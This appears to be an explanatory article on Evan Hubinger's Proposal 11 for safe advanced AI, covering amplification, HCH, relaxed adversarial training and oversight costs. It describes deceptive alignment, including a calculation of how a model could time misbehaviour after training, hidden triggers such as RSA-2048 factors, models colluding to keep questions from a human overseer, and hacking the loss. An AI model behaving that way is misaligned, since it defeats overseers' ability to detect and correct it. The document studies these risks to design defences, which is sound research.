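# Hubinger's Proposal 11: amplification alongside reinforcement learning, with relaxed adversarial training

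## What the proposal builds on and how it is judged

Amplification alongside reinforcement learning, with relaxed adversarial training, is a proposed method for building an advanced AI system that is both safe and useful. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described it in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, which appeared as a forum post in May 2020 and as a paper that December. It is the last of the eleven proposals and is in section 12 of the paper. Developers would train two models side by side. Each model is a neural network, and training gradually adjusts its internal numbers to lower a score called the loss. The agent, written π, learns to act in an environment by trial and reward, which is called reinforcement learning. The answerer, written M, learns to answer questions, including questions about the agent.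 After training, the developers would discard the agent and deploy only the answerer.

Hubinger warns that each of the eleven descriptions is a version chosen for analysis rather than a canonical one, and that the people who first had the idea might not endorse it. Most parts of the eleventh proposal come from a simpler one, imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*, Hubinger said they worked on that simpler proposal most and were probably most optimistic about it.

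### The four criteria

Hubinger judges every proposal on four counts:

- Outer alignment is about the objective. If training produced a model that really did optimise for it, would we like that model?
- Inner alignment is about whether training does produce a model that pursues the objective, and not one that pursues something else and happened to score well.
- Training competitiveness is about the cost of getting there: whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could afford the procedure without losing the lead.
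- Performance competitiveness is about the finished product, and whether it could do the work people want advanced AI to do.

The last two criteria are on the list because a proposal to do nothing would be safe but wouldn't help anyone. The first two are easier to distinguish with examples. The objective "make as many paperclips as possible" fails on outer alignment because a model that pursued it perfectly would do a great deal of harm in the process. An inner alignment failure can happen even when the objective is fine. For example, if developers train a model to reach the exit of a maze, and every training maze has a green arrow at the exit, the model may learn to head for green arrows instead. Developers wouldn't see this failure until the model was in a maze where the arrow was somewhere else.

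One reader of the forum post doubted that the two kinds of competitiveness are distinct. If more training always improves performance, the reader argued, then a weak model is just an undertrained one, and the only thing to measure is how steeply performance rises with resources. Another participant replied that most training setups level off, as the playing strength of the game-playing program AlphaZero did, and need better algorithms to go further. The reader accepted this for a single model but not for a family of models, since GPT-3 presumably cost more to train than GPT-2, and it got better results. For the eleventh proposal, the other participant's argument seems stronger, because amplification has a performance ceiling that more training can't raise, and the height of that ceiling is a separate question from how much training it takes to get near it.

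### Amplification and HCH

Hubinger uses the term amplification operator, or Amp(M), for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to M. Suppose the question is whether a town should repair its old bridge or build a new one, and M cannot yet answer it well. The human asks M what the repair would cost, how long the repaired bridge would last, and what a new one would cost. M can manage these smaller questions, and the human weighs its answers and writes a reply to the original one.

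Amp(M)'s answer should be better than anything M would have produced unaided, so the developers train M to give that answer on its own, in one go. For a language model, they can measure how closely M matches Amp(M) by the probability that M assigns to the words the human wrote. After enough training, M can handle questions on the scale of a bridge alone, and the human can use its answers as parts of something larger, such as a plan for all the town's roads. Then the cycle repeats. M can also take the human's place in some fraction of cases, more often where it is confident, which reduces the cost of human labour.

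Suppose the imitation is perfect and the starting model is M₀. Then M₁ answers like a human consulting M₀, and M₂ like a human consulting humans who consult M₀. If each human asks three questions, M₅ answers like a tree of 121 humans, with 243 calls to M₀ at the bottom. The starting model matters less as the tree deepens. The process converges to a fixed point, a model M* = Amp(M*), where adding a human changes nothing. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked with Hubinger at OpenAI, named this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is an unbounded tree of humans who answer questions by consulting one another. Reaching it exactly would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

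HCH is an idealisation, but people can reason about it. That is much of its appeal to Hubinger, who saw a real safety benefit in knowing what a model with zero loss would be. Knowing this does not settle whether HCH would be safe or clever enough.

### Deceptive alignment

Knowing the ideal end point does not guarantee that training will move the model towards it. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model, uses only the model's behaviour on sampled examples, and many different inner workings can produce the same good behaviour. *Deceptive Alignment*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, describes a particularly awkward case. A model with a goal of its own might come to represent the training objective and learn that training will modify it whenever it scores badly. Scoring well would then protect its goal. Deceptive alignment means behaving well in training in order to pursue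 a different goal later.

If a model in the maze chased green arrows during training, gradient descent would soon remove the habit. If it instead solved the mazes properly until deployment, it would keep the goal and could collect arrows from then on. Hubinger explained in the interview that this strategy makes sense only if the model cares about what happens beyond the current episode (a single run of the task) and understands that it is in training. Being able to tell training from deployment helps but isn't strictly necessary, since the model can gamble without knowing which it is in.

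Hubinger calculated the odds of such a gamble in 2019. Suppose training lasts n steps, deployment lasts m steps, and the model behaves well at each step with probability p. Suppose also that the model cannot tell the two phases apart, and that a single lapse in training is enough to expose it. The probability that it gets through training and then misbehaves at least once in deployment is pⁿ(1 − pᵐ). This is largest when pᵐ = n/(n + m), so a model that chooses p to maximise it, and survives training, will misbehave in deployment with probability m/(m + n). That probability is about 1 per cent if deployment is a hundredth as long as training, and one half if they are equally long. A popular system might run for much longer than it trained, which would raise the probability above one half.

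### Relaxed adversarial training

The usual remedy for rare failures is adversarial training. A second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the model behave badly, and training penalises the model for each one. Christiano saw that this can miss failures, because the adversary has to produce the input and there are some inputs that no one can produce.

The standard illustration is RSA-2048, a very large number that cryptographers published as a challenge. It is the product of two primes that nobody has found. A model could behave well unless its input contains those primes. The model can check for them with one multiplication, but the adversary would have to factor the number to produce them, so it will never find the trigger, however long training goes on. Someone may still publish the factors one day, and deployed models would then read them and misbehave.

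Relaxed adversarial training makes the adversary's job easier. It need only describe a situation ("the input contains a factorisation of RSA-2048") and does not have to construct it. Christiano and Hubinger call such a description a pseudo-input. Formally it is a condition, α, that is true of some inputs and false of others. An overseer then examines the model and judges what it would do if an input of that sort arrived. In Hubinger's version of 2019, the penalty on the model for a description α is

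P(α is true of x) × P(M behaves unacceptably on x, given that α is true of x)

where x is an input that M meets in deployment. "Unacceptably" is a narrow word here. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing of interest; the term covers the sort of conduct that nobody could excuse as an error. To put made-up numbers on it, if the factors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning up and the model would then almost certainly misbehave, the penalty is about 0.001. A situation with a 20 per cent chance of arising, in which the model would misbehave one time in a hundred, costs it 0.002. With accurate probabilities the product never exceeds the model's total chance of misbehaving, and it equals that total when the description covers every case of misbehaviour.

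Christiano's earlier form of the penalty was based on a yes-or-no judgment of whether the model is unacceptable on a given pseudo-input. It therefore relied heavily on the rules for what counts as a legitimate description. Without strict rules, an adversary could always offer "a set of inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", and no model could pass. Weighting by probability mostly solves this problem, because far-fetched situations add little to the penalty.

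In amplification, Amp(M), a human with M's help, proposes the description, estimates both probabilities and decides what is unacceptable. The second estimate can't always be made by sampling, because nobody can sample inputs that contain, for example, the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger argues that a condition M cannot recognise cannot affect what M does, so the overseer need only consider conditions that M can recognise, and Amp(M) should know about those too because it can consult M. The argument depends heavily on that last assumption, and whether such oversight would work is the main uncertainty about inner alignment.

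Hubinger's other trigger was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This was even harder than RSA-2048. Mathematicians know that RSA-2048 has factors, so an adversary can at least show that a triggering input exists, but in 2019 nobody could show that a proof of the hypothesis existed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, released a proof as 17 million lines in the proof language Lean, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it correct. A model that had carried this trigger since 2019 would have behaved well for seven years before anyone could have set it off. RSA-2048 has still not been factored. The largest RSA challenge number factored so far has 896 bits,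 and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judged RSA-2048 to be still out of reach of classical computers. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* listed it as unbroken on 1 December 2026.

### Checking for myopia instead of deception

To judge how M would act in situations that nobody can stage, an overseer has to look inside M with transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what a model computes. In the interview, Hubinger suggested finding an easily recognised set of models that includes all the deceptive ones, then training M to stay out of the whole set. He prefers this to checking for deception directly, which is unpromising because a deceptive model has every incentive to hide it. His approach also rules out some harmless models, but this does not matter as long as enough capable ones remain outside the set.

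The larger set Hubinger has in mind is the non-myopic models. A non-myopic model chooses its output by the consequences the output will have, whereas a myopic model chooses by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say. A deceptive model behaves well now to gain freedom later, which a myopic model has no reason to do. *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), which Hubinger posted under the name evhub, argues that an overseer needs to confirm a property of the model's mechanism, because confirming a property of its behaviour would mean testing every possible input. Inspection might be enough to confirm that the mechanism is myopic.

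One reader of that post pointed out that a system which cared only about the next second would still seize the world's resources in the first half-second if they helped in the next. This is a good objection to short time horizons, but it has less force against a model that only matches a fixed standard. Hubinger blurs this distinction a little in the interview, where the test is whether a model cares about reward beyond the current episode. A model that schemes within a single episode would pass that test. Another reader expected myopia to reduce a model's ability too much, and suggested penalising the model for gaining power instead. Hubinger replied that myopia helps under amplification. M is learning to imitate a human who consults M, so a far-sighted M could make its future task easier by giving that human blank answers. It would then only have to predict an unaided human. A myopic M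 would try to match the human as well as it can.

The proposal's weak point is checking whether a model is myopic. In 2020, someone asked Hubinger whether an algorithm could test for myopia or whether a person would have to judge. He answered that nobody really knew, and that finding out would require better transparency tools and better definitions.

### The agent and the question-answerer

The idea of adding a second model came out of a late 2019 discussion under the forum post *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, where "prosaic" means using today's machine learning methods. The post describes two bad options for safety researchers. They can train a system from scratch on a safe task, such as imitating humans, and fall behind rivals who train on whatever works best. Or they can train a cutting-edge system first and retrain it for safety afterwards, but by then it may have its own goals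 and be able to hide them.

As a middle course, Christiano proposed that developers maintain both an agent and a question-answerer throughout training, with each update improving both, so that the question-answerer "knows everything the agent knows". Christiano thought that adding the question-answerer only at the end would be inadequate, even leaving hidden goals aside, because it could not draw on the regularities the agent had learned from its main task. Its answers would therefore be less intelligent than the agent's actions, and people could not rely on them to specify a good reward or to decide what counts as catastrophic behaviour.

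The obvious worry was that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, would have been much worse at the game if it had learned to answer questions at the same time. Christiano split this into two empirical questions: whether a system that both plays and answers questions need be only slightly larger than one that just plays, and whether joint training could find it in only slightly more time. He thought the first reasonably likely and the second probably true, because the system only has to report what it has already learned. Hubinger was less sure that reinforcement learning was needed at all, and suspected that language data alone would be enough.

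Even so, Hubinger's *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (February 2020) takes up the suggestion. It quotes Christiano's comment and notes that it could be acted on with either a single model with a joint objective or a separate agent and question-answerer. The tenth of the eleven proposals uses the single model. The eleventh keeps the agent and question-answerer separate, gives each its own losses, and adds the step of discarding the agent, which Christiano's comment does not mention.

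## How the two models are trained, and at what cost

The agent, π, is meant to learn skills that the answerer, M, might not pick up from human answers alone, such as how to act well over many steps. M acquires these skills through a human. Hubinger wants M's answers to give the human everything needed to understand what π is doing and match its performance. Because M also learns to imitate the human it is helping, it should eventually be able to do alone what the two could do together, and the developers would no longer need π.

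### The procedure

Hubinger specifies what each model's objective contains and what happens at the end, but not the order of work within a round of training. One workable order is:

1. The agent acts in its environment and collects reward.
2. Amp(M), a human with M's help, inspects the agent and estimates the probability that it will behave deceptively or catastrophically. The developers adjust the agent to raise its reward and lower that probability.
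3. Amp(M) answers a batch of questions, and the developers adjust M to give the same answers unaided.
4. Amp(M) predicts what the agent will do next and how the environment will respond. The developers compare the predictions with what happened, and adjust M so that its help leads to better ones.
5. Amp(M) inspects M as it inspected the agent, and the developers adjust M to lower the estimated probability of bad behaviour.

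The developers repeat the round many times, so that the two models improve together. Then they discard the agent and deploy M alone.

In several of these steps the human is consulting M while the developers are changing it. For a related procedure, *Synthesizing amplification and debate* handles this with a "target network", a copy of M that the developers regularly update to match the latest version. The fourth step is also difficult because gradient descent, which works backwards through a neural network to find out which numbers to change, can't do so through a person. The developers would have to let M try several explanations and reinforce the ones that led to good predictions, or train another model to predict how the human reacts. Hubinger doesn't choose between these.

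### The two objectives as formulas

The agent's training maximises

reward(π) − λ × oversight(π)

and the answerer's training minimises

a × imitation(M) + b × prediction(M) + c × oversight(M)

Hubinger uses the symbols π, M and Amp(M) but describes the objectives in words and diagrams. The names of the terms and the weights λ, a, b and c are notation added here. The weights are positive numbers that the developers choose. The imitation loss is high when M would answer differently from Amp(M), and the prediction loss is high when Amp(M) predicts the agent or the environment badly. The oversight loss is Amp(M)'s estimate of the probability of deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. The model helping the human is also the model under inspection when Amp(M) oversees M, but not when it oversees the agent.

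A standard prediction loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the human gave to what happened, measured in nats. For example, suppose that an agent in a maze turns right at a certain junction with probability 0.9. A human who knows nothing about the agent gives each direction a probability of 0.5, so the loss is 0.693 nats whichever way the agent turns. If the human learns from M that the agent nearly always turns right there, and so gives that turn a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105 when the agent turns right and 2.303 when it turns left, which averages 0.325.

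If M exaggerated and the human said 0.99 as a result, the average loss would rise to 0.470. If the agent's choice is random, the average loss cannot fall below 0.325. But if the agent turns left only when the right-hand corridor is dark, and M detects this pattern and reports it to the human, the loss can fall almost to zero.

The agent's objective is its reward minus a penalty, which is a weight λ times the judged probability of catastrophe. Suppose λ is 1,000. Plan A earns a reward of 10 and has a 0.02 probability of catastrophe, so it scores 10 − 20 = −10. Plan B earns 7 with a probability of 0.001, so it scores 7 − 1 = 6. Training correctly favours B. But if Amp(M) misjudges A's risk as 0.002, A scores 10 − 2 = 8, and training favours A despite its higher risk.

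A heavier penalty can make up for some misjudgment, but the overseer's estimates still need to be roughly right. With λ above 3,000, the agent prefers B to A despite the tenfold error. With λ above 7,000, however, B scores less than zero, and the agent would do better to do nothing, assuming that inaction earns nothing and carries no risk. And if Amp(M) put the risk of A as low as 0.0014, no value of λ would lead the agent to choose B.

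### One model or two

Hubinger's tenth proposal, the single-model version, keeps the imitation loss and the oversight. Amp(M) itself acts in the environment, and M's training maximises the reward that Amp(M) earns. In the maze, the human would do the walking and ask M for directions, and M would score well if the human reached the exit. With d as one more weight, M's training minimises

a × imitation(M) + c × oversight(M) − d × reward(Amp(M))

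The tenth proposal rewards M for helping a human succeed, and the eleventh rewards it for helping a human predict what another model will do. Hubinger sees some advantages in the tenth. The reward gives M a richer signal than imitation alone, and M can learn long tasks directly, including those where it's hard to tell which early step led to success. The imitation loss also gives M some feedback in environments where reward is rare. In the eleventh proposal, the agent has to learn from delayed rewards, while M gets a score for each prediction.

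The eleventh design also needs less human time than the tenth. In the tenth, a human (or M standing in for one) takes part in every move, whereas in the eleventh the agent can run at machine speed and Amp(M) only has to predict a sample of its moves. But the developers have to pay for a second network, and M has to learn about the agent from outside.

This last point weakens Christiano's case for expecting the question-answerer to add little to the cost. His argument fits a question-answerer built on top of the agent, with direct access to what the agent has learned, but Hubinger's M is a separate model and may have to relearn much of it. A summary drafted for the Alignment Newsletter and posted under *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* was broadly optimistic, but it included a warning that the cost might turn out to be huge.

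### Weighting the losses

The balance between a, b and c matters because M has limited capacity. Suppose two versions of M pass oversight equally well. The first fits the agent more closely, with an imitation loss of 1.0 and a prediction loss of 0.325. The second fits human answers more closely, with an imitation loss of 0.9 and a prediction loss of 0.693. If a and b are both 1, the first version has the lower combined loss, at 1.325 against 1.593. If the developers reduce b to 0.1, the second does, at 0.969 against 1.033.

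Besides a fixed weighting, *Synthesizing amplification and debate* lists two other ways to combine a reward with an imitation loss. The developers can maximise the reward on condition that imitation stays above some baseline, or they can make the imitation loss part of the reward. They can also anneal the weights, which here means shrinking the influence of one loss, eventually to zero. Hubinger prefers to anneal towards the imitation loss because of how that affects the final model.

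Training M to predict the agent is supposed to make Amp(M) a better overseer of the agent. If b falls to zero while the agent is still learning, what M has learned about the agent will go out of date. It would be safer to stop training the agent before reducing b, but Hubinger gives no schedule.

### How often a human is involved

In this procedure, Amp(M) answers questions, predicts the agent, and oversees both the agent and M. No developer could pay people to do all of this at the scale of modern training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows a Microsoft AI chart of a million reinforcement-learning runs from a single day. The median software-engineering run took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Even if Amp(M) looked at only one run in a thousand, it would have a thousand to look at each day, some with hundreds of turns to predict.

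Hubinger would sometimes use M in place of the human, and he considers the result effectively the same. A footnote cites his *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (2019), on iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In that scheme, the human splits a question into two smaller ones. A second model, the adversary, predicts how well M would answer each, and the procedure mostly pursues the one with the worse predicted answer. If every question splits in two, a ten-level tree contains 1,023 questions, but following only the branch with the worse predicted answer at each split can take as few as ten. One reader suggested sending neither, one or both of the smaller questions to the human, depending on how good the adversary predicts M's answers would be.

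This saves a lot of labour if the adversary's predictions are good. If they aren't, M will keep learning from its own mistakes on questions that no human checks. Hubinger also pointed out a worse possibility, that M and the adversary might have goals of their own and cooperate so that the human almost never sees a particular question.

### What the proposal leaves open

Apart from the weights, one large gap is that Hubinger does not say which transparency tools would let a human estimate the chance of catastrophe, although steps 2 and 5 rely on such tools. If the tools are weak, the oversight loss might never become low enough for anyone to deploy M. Training M directly against the overseer's verdict makes it more likely to pass than occasional checks would, but takes more of the overseer's time.

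The other gap is the choice of environment. Hubinger expects the agent's value to depend heavily on how closely its task resembles imitating a human who answers questions. M would probably learn little from a StarCraft agent about whether a town should replace its bridge. For the tenth proposal, Hubinger suggests language modelling, or debates in which models try to win a human judge's approval, and these would suit the eleventh for the same reason. Developers today use more than one environment. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has several thousand, and the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents in which models departed from what people intended. M would have to help a human predict what an agent would do in all of them.

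### Whether a leading developer could afford it

Hubinger says training could be much cheaper than in other forms of amplification, because developers can train the agent by ordinary reinforcement learning "with minimal restrictions". It could also be much more expensive, because they have to train two models jointly and the agent may be hard for M to predict. The phrase "minimal restrictions" seems to understate the constraints a little, since the oversight loss is meant to steer the agent away from profitable plans like A, and somebody has to inspect the agent throughout training. Lambert's slides cite OpenAI's August 2026 estimate that monitoring its models' written reasoning, a lighter kind of supervision, added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running them. Hubinger's overseer has to do more than read, so it would probably cost more.

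By 2026 the leading developers were relying heavily on reinforcement learning, contrary to Hubinger's suspicion that language data would be enough. Had he been right, the agent would have been an unnecessary expense. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the second stage of training. Models learn to predict text in the first stage, pretraining, and learn to solve science problems and write code in the second. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but 凤凰网科技 reports from Kaplan's article that they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 but scored 12 points less.

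Lambert reproduces a chart by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which post-training and reinforcement learning grow from 5 per cent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55 per cent in late 2026, while pretraining shrinks from 67 to 7 per cent, though the later quarters are estimates. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI's best models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning explains both, although others attribute the second speed-up to AI agents helping with the research.

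It helps the proposal that a rival would be paying for something like the agent anyway, so the extra cost is M, the human's time and the oversight.

### Is predicting the agent just distillation?

Hubinger hoped that M would not be too expensive because its prediction task is "effectively just model distillation", which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers could already do this fairly well in 2020, and the evidence is now much better. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large model, R1, that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. The company then trained smaller models, without reinforcement learning, to reproduce 800,000 samples generated with R1. For comparison, it trained one of the same base models, with 32 billion parameters, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of R1's samples. The table gives the percentage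 of problems each model solved.

| Test | 32B model trained on R1's outputs | Same base model after reinforcement learning | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 72.6 | 47.0 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 94.3 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 62.1 | 55.0 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2 | 40.2 | 65.9 |

The student was about a twentieth of R1's size but scored within about ten points of it on every test. It also scored well above the model that had learned by trial and reward, except on MATH-500, where all three did well. DeepSeek-AI counts about 5,000 GPU-hours for producing the fine-tuning data, against 142,000 for training R1 and its precursor R1-Zero. Those figures leave out the students' own training.

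Distillation may even give a student abilities that it could not have reached alone. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning stayed within the range of problems its base model could solve, while a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 went beyond its base model's range. The reinforcement learning result may not hold for the much larger runs of 2026, but the distillation result is encouraging for M, which has to acquire skills that only the agent has practised.

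Developers now use distillation to build their main models. In one method, they train a set of specialist models with reinforcement learning, then distil them all into a single student, which becomes the final model. Lambert traces this method to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, and developers also used it for DeepSeek V4 and the latest GPT models. Hubinger's procedure is similar in outline, since one model learns by reinforcement and another is deployed. The similarity suggests that training a second model is not in itself too expensive for a leading developer.

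But M's task is harder than that of R1's students, which were given R1's complete solutions and only had to make the same words more probable. Nobody had to understand the solutions. M has to give a human information that makes the agent's behaviour predictable, and the human has limited time and may not follow the explanation.

One shortcut makes the two tasks almost the same. At the junction in the maze, M could learn to copy the agent internally and output "right, with probability 0.9". A human who trusted this output would reach the minimum loss of 0.325 without learning anything about why the agent turns right. In that case Hubinger's comparison with distillation is fair, but the human has gained little that helps with oversight, because how often the agent turns right at a familiar junction is a poor guide to what it would do in a new situation.

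The shortcut is also less useful when the agent's outputs are long. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 mathematics competitions, and no human could assign a probability to every token. M would have to summarise, and a summary that lets someone anticipate the result is harder to produce than a copy. M also has to keep up with an agent that is still changing, whereas R1 was finished before its students began training. M must help predict the environment and keep imitating Amp(M) as well. The *DeepSeek-R1* results are good evidence that M could copy the agent with little compute, but the compute needed to make the agent predictable to a person remains unknown.

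Hubinger reports no experiment with the whole procedure, and no later one seems to have been published. A small trial would not need a frontier model. Researchers could train an agent in a simple environment and measure how well people predict its behavior in unfamiliar situations, first with an M that only reports the agent's likely moves and then with one that has to explain them.

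## What the deployed model would be: outer alignment and performance

If developers could carry out this training, they would end up with one model, M, that answers questions. Hubinger bases the case for both its safety and its usefulness on the claim that, at the lowest possible loss, M is HCH, the unbounded tree of humans consulting one another. If that is right, Proposal 11 has the same outer alignment and performance as ordinary imitative amplification, and the agent affects only how M becomes HCH.

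An objective passes Hubinger's test of outer alignment if every model that achieves the best possible score on it is at least trying to do what we want. The word "trying" allows for honest mistakes, which HCH would make. No real model will reach the optimum, but Hubinger thinks it still matters. A score that tracks what developers want from a weak model often stops tracking it when a stronger model pushes the score higher. Developers have less reason to fear this if they know that any model with the best possible score would be one they like, although problems can still arise before a model reaches that score.

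### Two routes to HCH

The developers can reach HCH by annealing b, the weight on the prediction loss, to zero. Apart from oversight, that leaves only the imitation loss, which is lowest when M answers exactly as a human consulting M would, as is true of HCH.

They can also leave b unchanged, provided that HCH can fully predict the agent and its environment, and that a, the weight on the imitation loss, stays above zero. Hubinger gives no derivation, but it is short. If no model has a lower imitation, prediction, or oversight loss than HCH, then no model can have a lower weighted sum of the three, whatever the weights are. Another model could tie with HCH only by matching it on every term with a positive weight. If a were zero, a model could match HCH's total loss by passing oversight and helping a human predict the agent, even if its answers to all other questions were useless.

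HCH fully predicts the agent only if it reaches the lowest possible prediction loss in every situation the agent meets. In the earlier maze example, it would have to notice if the agent's turns depended on whether a corridor was dark.

If HCH falls short, the imitation and prediction losses pull M in different directions. A toy model, which is not Hubinger's, shows by how much. Let x be M's distance from HCH, and suppose that M would help a human predict the agent best at x = 1. Leaving oversight aside, training minimises

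a·x² + b·(x − 1)²

The slope of this curve is 2ax + 2b(x − 1), which is zero at x = b/(a + b).

| Weight on prediction | M's distance from HCH, x | Prediction error, (x − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| b equal to a | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| b a tenth of a | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| b annealed to zero | 0 | 1 |

If HCH could predict the agent perfectly, the second term would be b·x² instead, and the minimum would be at x = 0 for any weights. When HCH can't, annealing still leads to HCH, but M loses whatever it had learned about the agent that HCH could not work out. M has already lost most of that knowledge when b is a tenth of a.

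A small x doesn't guarantee safety either, since a model could match HCH on nearly every question and give a disastrous answer to one. For the tenth proposal, Hubinger considers holding M within a fixed distance of HCH, and says the result would depend on how developers measure the distance and how well HCH tolerates small changes. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a common safeguard, penalising a reinforcement-learning system for straying from a trusted model that only predicts, does not reliably control the system. The result concerns models that pursue reward, which M does not, but it is a reason not to assume that M would be safe just because it is close to HCH.

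### What the argument takes for granted

The claim about minimal loss depends on further conditions that Hubinger does not examine for the eleventh proposal. One involves the oversight loss, which remains in the sum even when b is zero. In a footnote on the simpler proposal, Hubinger says it must be possible to convince the overseer that some perfect imitator of HCH is not catastrophic, and the same must hold here. At the optimum the overseer is also HCH, because a human consulting HCH is HCH. So HCH has to inspect a network that imitates it and find nothing alarming. If HCH estimates the risk at 1 per cent, perhaps because it cannot interpret part of the network, then a simpler model with worse answers but a lower estimated risk might have a lower total loss.

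HCH also has to be the only model that agrees with a human who consults it. If the human repeats whatever M answers, every possible M has an imitation loss of zero, and the other two losses determine which one training favours. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem, in which a model believes it is predicting its own output, so anything it writes is a correct prediction.

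No developer would knowingly hire such a human, but there are subtler cases. In a comment on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a reader called cousin_it imagined an answer that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano conceded that the definition allows a whole class of solutions if chains of questions can go on forever, and that ruling out the bad ones would take work. Other readers suggested that the human should answer easy questions unaided and consult M only about questions smaller than the current one. This would leave only one solution, because the answers to the smallest questions would not depend on M, and they would settle the answers to the next size up, and so on to the top. The developers would need staff who never broke the rule and a usable way to measure a question's size.

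The hardest condition to meet is that HCH can fully predict the agent, because it conflicts with Hubinger's defence of HCH's safety. He defends it on the grounds that HCH is only a lot of humans, and developers can tell them not to do reckless things such as running arbitrary computer programs. But the agent is a program, and the surest way to predict it is to work through its calculations. For a network with 32 billion parameters, this takes roughly 64 billion additions and multiplications per token, which an unbounded tree of people could share out. The environment often runs on code as well. If the agent is writing software, the result of its next test depends on what the software does, so somebody in the tree would have to trace the code.

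Humans who obeyed the ban could not always make these predictions, so the developers would have to anneal the prediction loss to zero to get HCH. If the humans ignored the ban, they might predict perfectly, but the tree would then contain a working copy of the agent, and the argument that HCH consists only of humans would no longer apply. A weaker rule might let people run the agent's calculations as long as they treated the result purely as data, but somebody would still have to show that nobody in the tree acted on the result.

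### What HCH's safety costs

Such bans limit what the tree can do, even when there is no agent to predict. William Saunders and Wei Dai, two researchers who had written about amplification, discussed this with Hubinger online in 2020. Saunders argued that most of the safety came from the bans. Without them, people in the tree could search for the answer that a human would approve of most, which might be a misleading one. Banning such searches would help, but Saunders suspected that many problems need them, including finding better ways to split up questions than people use now. He agreed that imitation was probably safer for problems that people could solve without searching.

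Dai's objection came from a version of HCH designed to resist manipulation. In a large tree, a threat or a misleading philosophical argument that corrupts one person can spread to others through the answers. Christiano proposed showing each person very little at a time. He guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would be safe and one of 10³⁰ would not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ inputs is only enough for two-word phrases. Dai doubted that people who saw so little could do complex tasks except by carrying out the steps of a program, which is what Hubinger wanted to forbid. Hubinger answered that he did not expect such restricted humans to achieve much, and that people would need to see more. Showing them more makes the ban easier to keep, but it leaves the tree open to the manipulation Christiano was trying to prevent.

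Dai also pointed out that anyone can make HCH safe by telling its humans to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so calling it aligned means little without saying how capable it is. Hubinger accepted this and restated his view that an HCH of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. This is plausible, but it moves the difficulty from outer alignment to performance. The two criteria then have to be judged together, because the instructions that make HCH safe enough may leave it too weak to be worth building.

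Rohin Shah, reviewing the eleven proposals for the Alignment Newsletter, questioned judging an objective by its optimum. Shah noted that for almost any loss that runs on a real computer, the best policy is arguably to hack the computer so that it reports a loss of zero, or of minus infinity. Hubinger answered a similar objection by saying that the ways of hacking a loss are part of its specification, so a hackable loss fails the test. That is consistent, but it means M tends to HCH only under a loss that nothing can tamper with. Shah thought these odd optima may not matter in practice, in which case a reassuring optimum may not matter much either.

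### Whether perfect prediction is safe

Hubinger thinks another of the eleven proposals, Microscope AI, is probably not outer aligned, for a reason that seems to apply to this one too. In Microscope AI, developers train a model to predict some data and then study its internals to learn what it has discovered, without ever letting it act. Hubinger's reason is Christiano's argument about an ideal predictor. Such a predictor gives weight to every program that could have produced its data, and more weight to simpler ones. Some of those programs might describe worlds containing intelligent beings, who could reproduce our data faithfully until the predictor relied on their output, and then feed it a false prediction when it suited them.

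M also learns by prediction, since imitating a human means predicting what the human would write. One critic of Hubinger's paper argued that Microscope AI and imitative amplification must therefore pass or fail together on this point, and that both pass. A model with the lowest possible loss on all the data it ever receives can't deceive anyone, because each false prediction would raise its loss. The scheming beings remain a danger, but only for a predictor that has seen limited data and may be wrong about the rest, so they are a problem of inner alignment. Shah agreed, and this seems the better reading of Hubinger's definition, which also removes the inconsistency.

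Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, doubt that the danger exists. They argue that to reproduce our data, the beings would have to pick out our world from all those worth exploiting, and the right place within it. A predictor could more simply suppose that the data came directly from such a world, so it would give the beings little weight. Cohen and Hutter also argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be a very poor one. That second argument is less reassuring about M, which is meant to imitate a vast tree of people that has never existed.

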